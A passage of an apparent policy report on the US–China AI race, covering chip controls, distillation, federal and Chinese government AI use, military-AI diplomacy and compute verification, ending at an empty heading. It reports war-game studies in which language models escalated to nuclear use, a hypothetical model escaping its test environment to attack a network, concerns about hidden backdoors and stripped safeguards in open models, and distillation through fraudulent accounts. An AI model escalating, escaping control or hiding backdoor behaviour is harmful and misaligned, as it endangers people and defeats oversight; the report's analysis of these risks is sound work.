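China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures if it continued, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China had already tightened controls on drones and drone parts going to the United States in August, an example of what such countermeasures might look like. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) shows that the drone controls were a response to American telecoms and homeland-security rules, not chip controls. They are still relevant to the race because the Pentagon wants cheap drones in large numbers.

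### Nvidia chips and the PLA

Chinese military buyers wanted American chips before the controls began. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET identified 97 AI chips in PLA purchase records from 2020, and American companies had designed nearly all of them. Demand continued after the ban. Reuters reported in January 2024 that a PLA unit in Wuxi had sought three of Nvidia's A100 chips and one H100. Harbin Institute of Technology, which is under US sanctions for its military links, had bought six A100s to train a model. Some PLA units have since asked for Nvidia chips to run DeepSeek.

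These orders are very small, and no export rule is likely to stop a determined army from getting six chips. The controls are more likely to limit the supply to companies, which need thousands of chips to train a model that the PLA may then download and adapt. Their effect on Chinese forces is therefore mostly indirect and probably takes years to appear.

### Distillation

Chinese developers can partly make up for their shortage of chips through distillation. They send many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", record its answers and train a weaker "student" to produce similar ones. This requires only the teacher's outputs, so an ordinary customer account is enough. Chinese military researchers have used the method on a small scale with older American models.

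Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that distillation is a major driver of China's progress and makes chip controls insufficient. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the Stanford team started from Llama and trained it on answers from an OpenAI model. The $600 did not include the cost of training Llama itself. A Chinese company that distils Claude still needs a good model of its own and the chips to train it. It also has to wait for each Claude model to be released, so distillation is better for keeping close behind US developers than for overtaking them.

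In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, but its accusation was specific, and it suggests that a company's own ban on Chinese customers is easy to evade.

Export law does little to prevent distillation. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models, but the November 2026 rule removed that control. Keeping it would not have stopped this, because a developer can distil a model without having its weights.

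Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison officers in the laboratories, get exclusive use of some new models before their public release, and quickly adapt them with fresh military data. His aim is a head start over China. Early access could also allow more time for testing, because Hegseth's 30-day period starts only at public release, but the Pentagon could just as easily use the extra weeks to deploy sooner.

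### Selling to a rival

The chip sales suggest that staying ahead of China is not the Trump administration's only aim. The tariff and the share of Nvidia's revenue brought in money, the H20 decision was part of a trade bargain, and Nvidia had unusually good access to the officials who regulated it. The White House published a technology strategy in August 2026. *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military* (Tucker, 2026) credits it with provisions to encourage innovation, but the strategy did not settle chip policy, which changed again three months later.

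Supporters of the sales reply that selling chips to China is a way of competing with it. They argue that Chinese developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch, and that Washington will be able to threaten to cut off the supply. Huang said in April that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the country. The January rule also tried to preserve the American lead by limiting chip speed and sales volume.

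Chip sales can make China dependent on American suppliers only if Beijing allows the purchases, and it refused most of the H200s on offer. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than rely on better American ones. Chinese laboratories apparently kept training their best models on Nvidia hardware, though, so some dependence remains.

Critics of the controls also argue that they speed up Chinese self-reliance. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting lead without investment at home. Beijing was reluctant to buy even when Washington was willing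 to sell, which suggests that it would have pursued self-reliance without the controls too, though perhaps less urgently.

### Two opposite effects on safety

Controls could make the race safer by widening the American lead, or more dangerous by increasing hostility. The simplest racing models include both effects.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, has estimated the effect on the lead in computing power. It compared strict enforcement with a deal that lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. Strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in 2027 from about six times China's computing power to 12. The advantage in 2030 would depend heavily on how many chips China can make itself:

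| Chinese chip production | US advantage in 2030 under a deal | US advantage in 2030 under strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

If the argument about self-reliance is right, and strict enforcement made Chinese production grow quickly instead of slowly, the United States would have the same fivefold advantage in 2030 as under a deal, and a larger one in the years before. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and an advantage in chips does not necessarily bring an equally large lead in models. American companies already have several times China's computing power, but their models are only months ahead.

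For a wider lead to improve safety, the United States also has to use it for that purpose. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of controls argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Little evidence so far shows that a lead produces caution. Hegseth thought the United States was ahead when he told the Pentagon to treat slowness as the greater risk.

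The evidence that controls make China less careful with AI is also weak. No public evidence shows that a Chinese company or military unit dropped a safety check because of them. Beijing's anger at the controls and its rush to make its own chips are well documented, but neither shows that China is deploying AI without testing it.

A more plausible drawback of the controls is that the shortage of chips encourages Chinese companies to release open-weight models. The companies then do not have to run the models for every user, but nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models, however, and might have done so even if they had all the chips they wanted.

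## AI in civilian government in both countries

Chinese local government offices began installing DeepSeek's open-weight models within weeks of the release of R1 in January 2025. American agencies have also adopted AI quickly, mostly from American companies. Civil servants in both countries use it to draft documents, answer questions from the public, handle benefits and help the police. Mistakes in this work kill people less often than mistakes in military targeting, but they can leave someone wrongly denied a benefit, misdiagnosed or detained.

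### The American rules

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a statement of policy rather than a law, under the title "Winning the Race". One of its many aims was to give every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model access to one. Despite its title, the plan justified using AI in government as a way to improve service. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) quotes the plan's stated purpose for this use, which was to "help deliver the highly responsive government the American people expect and deserve".

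Agencies had received binding instructions three months earlier, in two memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises them for the president. Because the memos aren't statutes, a later administration can replace them, as this one replaced President Biden's.

The first, M-25-21, is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights, safety or access to things such as housing, credit and public benefits. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for each such use:

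- test the system before deployment;
- write an impact assessment, which somebody who did not develop the system must review;
- monitor how it performs;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep suitable human oversight;
- give people affected by a decision a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary. Small, short pilot projects are exempt.

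These rules don't apply to national security systems. They are much stricter than Hegseth's orders to the Pentagon, which treat testing as a possible obstacle.

They are also narrower than the Biden rules, which covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The new rules cover only AI that is a principal basis for the outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found that 32 had lost the stricter label and eight had gained it. Nine of the 32 were in law enforcement at the Justice Department. One group of downgraded tools helps FBI field offices sort threats. Such tools can affect which threat an agent looks at first without being a principal basis for an arrest.

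The second memo, OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers purchasing. It directs agencies to avoid depending on one vendor, to try products in realistic conditions where practicable, and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The memo also makes it US policy to "maximize the use" of AI developed and produced in the United States, though it does not ban foreign models.

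### Licences for a dollar

The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, then arranged for agencies to get frontier models almost free. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered a year's use of their models for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. xAI offered Grok for 42 cents in September. The companies presumably hoped that agencies would keep paying once their staff were used to the products.

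When a licence is nearly free, managers have less reason to ask whether the tool is worth having. The low price is also hard to reconcile with the instruction to avoid dependence on a vendor, because staff who have built their work around one chatbot will find it hard to switch when the price goes up.

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, but sources differ on the 2024 total and therefore on the growth rate. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports growth of 105 percent, from 1,757. Brookings reports 69 percent, which matches the 2024 total of 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. NASA's increase from about 18 uses to 425, reported by FedScoop, accounts for at least a fifth of the overall increase under either 2024 total. Better reporting by agencies explains some of the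 rest.

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only 1,818 of the uses were deployed or in pilots. The list leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any use of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency. It shows where agencies use AI better than it shows how much they use it. About half of the Social Security Administration's uses support benefits and other services, and just over half of the Justice Department's support law enforcement.

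### What happened at the deadline

Agencies classed 445 of their AI uses as high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risk. Where that information is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the agency did the testing.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done by 3 April. The Labor Department, NASA and several others had met the AI risk management requirements. Some had reclassified AI uses, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline altogether. Homeland Security and Justice were among those behind, and they run much of federal policing, where an error can lead to an arrest.

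Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of Homeland Security, moved its licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot" status without explaining why, and deleted its entries on the safeguards. FedScoop adds that those entries had only ever read "in-progress", and that the department had described the tool as operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices only if they are limited in scale and duration. If agents kept using the tool as before, the only effect of the new label was to remove a legal obligation.

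### Chatbots in veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public hospital system, reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, far more than any other agency. FedScoop listed it among the agencies that had met the April deadline. Two months later, its inspector general, an independent auditor inside the department, found a serious gap.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Neither is designed for clinical work, but clinicians were using them for patient records. The department had not classed them as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026), and nobody checked the prompts or answers centrally. A summary that leaves out an allergy could therefore go into a patient's record, and only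 the clinician who asked for it would have a chance to notice.

VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a warning sent to the department on 15 January, says that the health service had no formal process for reporting and tracking the risks of generative AI. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) shows that the auditors considered this urgent, because they sent the warning before they had finished their interviews. They described a danger to patients but did not give a number of injuries, which would be hard to count in a hospital system that doesn't track a tool's errors.

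VA could miss this and still meet the deadline because the rules depend on how an agency classifies each use. A chatbot bought for office work looks low-risk, but the risk rises if a doctor pastes in a patient's notes. VA was also piloting a tool designed to draft clinical notes. FedScoop reports that this tool seemed to have more governance than the general chatbot, which clinicians could already open on their computers.

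The chatbots fit the definition of risky deployment because they entered clinical use without the review that their actual use called for. FedScoop links the lack of safeguards to a domestic cause, the administration's push to reduce oversight.

The problem extends beyond VA. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September another inspector general told the Small Business Administration it needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses. M-25-21 had given major agencies 90 days to convene such a board, so the deadline would have been July 2025.

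### AI Plus and DeepSeek in Chinese offices

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan sets a target penetration rate for new intelligent devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The targets cover the whole country, not only government offices, and it isn't obvious what a penetration rate for agents would measure. Public administration is one of the plan's six areas, along with science, industry, consumption, public welfare and international cooperation. Like the American Action Plan, it is policy and not a statute, but Chinese local officials have strong career reasons to show they are carrying out a central plan.

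China's AI Plus plan is mainly about putting AI to use. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that the Chinese term "general AI" refers to development goals such as higher manufacturing productivity. The commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI two years earlier. The phrase "AI Plus" had already appeared in China's annual government work report in March 2024, so the plan was not a reply to the American plan issued a month before it.

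Local governments had started using AI well before the plan came out. In February 2025, the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 DeepSeek-based "digital employees" for 240 kinds of task. The district reported that they cut document review time by 90 percent and corrected formatting with over 95 percent accuracy, though neither figure measures whether the documents' content was correct. Futian also assigned each digital employee a human "guardian" to supervise it.

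Beijing soon worried about waste and errors, and in October 2025 the internet regulator and the state planning agency issued guidelines on government use of large models. Under the guidelines, county governments should normally share the computing power and models of higher authorities rather than install their own. Officials should treat models as assistants, guard against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and keep state secrets out of them. The agencies also warned against "digital formalism" (technology that exists for show and gives junior staff more work).

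China's central agencies probably wrote these guidelines because they had seen duplication and careless use. But the guidelines are general and don't identify specific offices that made mistakes or citizens who were harmed, and China has no independent inspectors general who publish reports like the one on the VA.

### The House report on Chinese models

American companies have also been adopting Chinese models, and on 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report calling for limits. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP had investigated for seven months and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws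 rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

The chairs found that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price. They concluded that the Chinese models are widely used in the United States and that much of this use is hard to track. The difficulty of tracking weakens their claim of wide use, because untraced use can't be measured.

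They see two main dangers. The first is dependence on the models, which they compare to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone companies kept buying that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress then had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They warn that what is "cheap to adopt can become costly to depend on". The same is true of a one-dollar licence from an American company. The second danger is hidden behaviour that ordinary tests may not detect. Senator Tom Cotton had also warned of backdoors in a July letter, reported in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

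It is reasonable to worry about hidden behaviour in a model that writes government software. DeepSeek's own website and app raise a separate problem. The Select Committee described them in 2025 as a channel for collecting Americans' data, CyberScoop reported. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers doesn't have to send anything to China.

The report's strongest evidence concerns hacking. It cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The chairs estimate that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars. But attackers can download the model whatever American companies do, so this is a reason to strengthen defences rather than to change which models Airbnb uses.

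The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was still moving through Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

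A bar on using Chinese models in contract work would fill a gap in the policy. M-25-22's preference for American products applies to AI that agencies buy, but not to AI that a contractor uses incidentally on the job. An agency could buy only American models and still receive code that a contractor wrote with a Chinese one.

### Cost, politics and the choice of supplier

American officials mentioned the race, but most of the reasons they gave for adopting AI were about money and bureaucracy. M-25-21 opens with President Trump's order to advance "global AI dominance". When the White House (2025) announced the memos, the federal chief information officer's office blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

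Both governments would very probably have adopted AI in their offices even without the rivalry between them. Three consecutive American administrations have promoted it, starting with a 2020 order from Trump's first term, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses how much of the earlier policy survived in 2025. This continuity isn't conclusive, since the rivalry already existed in 2020. Singapore is a better comparison because it isn't racing to build frontier AI, and its adoption rate across the civilian economy is more than twice the American one.

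Staff cuts by American politicians also explain some of the pressure on safeguards. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, said in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He would let agents work alone only with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, and he also wanted more regulation of AI (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping humans involved.

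The rivalry is much clearer in the choice of supplier. The US government prefers American AI, and members of Congress want to exclude Chinese models by law. Chinese offices use DeepSeek and other domestic models, though they have little choice, because the leading American companies don't sell their models in China. The preference for domestic suppliers also has other causes. The United States has had a Buy American law since 1933, and most governments would hesitate to put citizens' records into a foreign system. Domestic politics also affects which American companies get the work. Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, which they had listed in 25 uses, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services.

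Excluding a supplier can make government AI safer if the supplier's models contain something hidden that tests would miss. But agencies may then rush to replace those models without enough testing, a risk the Pentagon took when it dropped Claude. The House chairs themselves expect that replacing an embedded model can take months.

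## Attempts to limit the race by agreement

The United States and China have discussed the dangers of AI and agreed on a few points. The best known is that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and American officials were urging China and Russia to do the same. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) mentions that each country had co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations.

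Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point.

The statement is political, with no inspectors or penalties, and a later leader on either side could drop it. According to the White House readout, both leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but the readout doesn't define what would be imprudent.

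The 2024 statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still report incoming missiles, estimate who fired them and recommend a response, and a president might have only minutes to disagree. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly dismissed a satellite warning of five American missiles. A person who approved whatever the warning system recommended would satisfy the statement's wording, but would not have caught that false alarm. In February 2023 American diplomats published broader draft principles, which called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They left that sentence out of the final version in November.

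Neither country was known to be planning to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so they probably gave up very little by promising not to. The promise could still be useful, because a state has more reason to automate its nuclear forces if it fears that its rival has done so.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how AI might handle this kind of decision by having language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The three scenarios were a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

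All five models tended to escalate, even in the peaceful scenario, and did so in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. They often built up arms in response to one another. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model, which once justified a nuclear strike with "We have it! Let's use it," was the base version of GPT-4, which had not had the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm.

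The averages depend on the researchers' scoring system. A nuclear attack counted for 60 points, other violence for 28 and a peaceful move for minus two, so 30 peaceful moves cancelled one nuclear attack. The sudden jumps are the more important finding because they don't depend much on the exact weights.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action that didn't have to match it. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

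At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model surrendered or made a real concession, though they sometimes reduced the violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but became much more aggressive as a deadline approached, and a real nuclear crisis would probably have deadlines too.

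Part of this escalation came from the rules of Payne's simulation, which included accidents that could make an action more severe than the one the model chose. The models also faced no real consequences and may have treated the crisis as a game to win. The simulation had no matching group of human players. *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 214 national security experts with teams simulated by models in a fictional US–China crisis. The humans and the models agreed on many choices but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models' behaviour changed with the instructions they received.

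These studies don't give the probability that an AI would start a nuclear war, and developers have since replaced all the models tested. They do show that a model's good behaviour in an office is poor evidence of how it would behave in a crisis. The results apply to advice as much as to launch decisions. A model that leans towards escalation could influence a president without controlling a weapon, and the 2024 statement doesn't rule that out.

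### The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Official talks on AI have continued under Trump. He and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expected to meet again in Miami in December.

The May meeting produced little on AI that either side could act on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were discussing "guardrails", according to The Pioneer's *Trump Xi Summit 2026* (2026). The countries also created a Board of Trade, but its work seemed to exclude AI and military technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

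In September the two sides set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges on AI during trade talks a few days earlier. The White House calls the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to the term. But the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

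If, for example, an experimental American model escaped its test environment and attacked a Chinese network, a prompt call through the warning channel might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. However, the caller would have to admit losing control of the model and perhaps reveal what it can do. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

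US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would help with safety without requiring either country to reveal its best model. But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026), and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

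The most ambitious promise came from the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, though only the US side has described it. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version is much weaker because it would allow a general to start an operation and leave a swarm of drones to choose every target.

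Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes neither version. It reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military promise would work. The 2024 statement covers much less but is better documented, because both governments put it in writing.

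During the same visit, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He, Xi and Vladimir Putin also declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) does not list AI among the points of agreement.

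Bessent's Treasury has handled most of the talks, alongside trade negotiations, but the armed forces would have to carry out any promise about military operations. The next session of the AI dialogue was due in November, but neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's interview mentions it.

### Declarations and votes

Larger groups of countries have tried to agree on rules for military AI. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries had joined by the end of 2024. Their promises include legal reviews, realistic testing, senior oversight of the most consequential systems, and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding, and China has not joined.

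The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed 20 principles on human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since each wants responsible rules but fears accepting limits that its adversaries ignore.

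A United Nations group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under a treaty on inhumane weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. Its latest mandate was to work out elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, not to write a treaty. The General Assembly, which decides by majority, has passed resolutions on the subject, but they aren't binding.

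| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| November 2023 | US political declaration | Led it | Did not join |
| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 152 votes to 4 | For | Abstained |
| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 164 votes to 6 | Against | Abstained |
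| February 2026 | REAIM principles, A Coruña | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The United States stopped supporting these texts after its government changed, and the new administration's general dislike of international rules is enough to explain the shift. Chinese behaviour doesn't explain it, since China had already declined to back several of the texts while the Biden administration was still signing. Fear of China may also have made the new administration more hostile to limits.

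China says it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 paper, its diplomats proposed to prohibit only systems that are lethal, run without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by themselves beyond what humans expect. A weapon would apparently need all five features to be banned. Armies are unlikely to want such a weapon, so the ban would affect almost none of the autonomous drones in development. The United States opposes a new treaty and relies on national policies such as Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons after review. In practice, both positions allow the two armed forces to continue their current weapons programmes.

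### The 2026 proposals to slow down

Most of these texts concern how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about the speed of development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not call for American companies to stop alone.

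Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

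An American law would bind American laboratories but have little power over Chinese ones. Amodei had addressed this problem in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that denying chips to autocracies would delay them by a few years and that democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully. His strategy therefore depends on keeping a lead, while the employees' letter puts more weight on international action.

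The main objection to slowing down is that it would give China the lead. Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk for the United States (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Axios reported a different objection from David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competitors.

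The objection about China is serious because the American lead is small. If American models are four to nine months ahead, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between about a fifth and three quarters of that lead. Repeated waits could eliminate it if Chinese developers kept their current pace.

They might not, though, because Chinese companies learn partly from American releases, including through distillation. If American models arrived later, that source of progress would slow too. As described, the wait would apply only to using a new model for further development, so it wouldn't stop a company from selling the model. It would also matter less if the United States enforced its chip controls strictly, though it hasn't done so consistently.

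Supporters can also answer that Bessent's claim assumes an American victory would be safe, which it would not be if the winner lost control of its AI. The strength of this reply depends on how likely that is, which the required assessments and tests would be meant to find out.

Sacks's charge is harder to assess. Large companies can pay for audits more easily than small ones, and all the leaders who backed the September call have a commercial interest in the rules. But a compulsory wait between models would most restrict the companies with the strongest models, so their request for one suggests that staying ahead is not their only aim.

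### What China says

Chinese officials have offered to cooperate on safety but have not publicly agreed to slow down. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. China's AI Plus plan points towards faster adoption, although a country could use more AI and still limit the most dangerous training.

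Chinese scholars are fairly hopeful about talks. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising" after the Beijing summit and thought the meeting had put AI on a more pragmatic footing. One contributor to the Stanford DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the summit's less noticed achievements included "institution-building efforts" to deal with vulnerabilities the two countries share.

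Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, researchers including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao joined Western colleagues in proposing "red lines" for AI. They said no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. They were speaking for themselves, but their statement is evidence that some people in China take these dangers seriously.

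Beijing also has reason to distrust American proposals. If the United States restricts China's access to chips and then suggests that everyone slow down, China could see the offer as a way to freeze the American lead. Amodei's strategy has this problem, because the chip controls that would make it safer for the United States to slow down also make a joint slowdown less attractive to China.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

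Neither country is likely to accept a burdensome limit unless it can check that the other is keeping to it. Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to check, because they need so much equipment. California's law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would occupy roughly 29,000 Nvidia H200 chips for 100 days if they ran at 40 percent of their top speed. With their servers and cooling, the chips might draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

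Inspectors could track AI chips from the factory using sales records, serial numbers and visits. They could also find large data centres in satellite images by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But the images can't show what the chips are doing, and a data centre training a new model can look the same as one serving customers.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell the difference in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

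1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a full log of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and check that their records match the log.
4. They repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the log is genuine.

By checking enough chips, inspectors would probably catch a developer that had secretly trained a larger model than the agreement allowed. Inspections fail if a country has chips the inspectors don't know about, and China makes more of its own every year. Better algorithms reduce the computing power a given ability requires, so the limit would have to fall over time. The inspectors would also need some access to valuable secrets.

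Using the chips' own reporting functions to verify a treaty is politically difficult. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. An American chip that reports on its Chinese owner might help with verification, but it could equally be used for spying, so the two countries would probably have to design or examine such a system together.

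### Software inside a weapon

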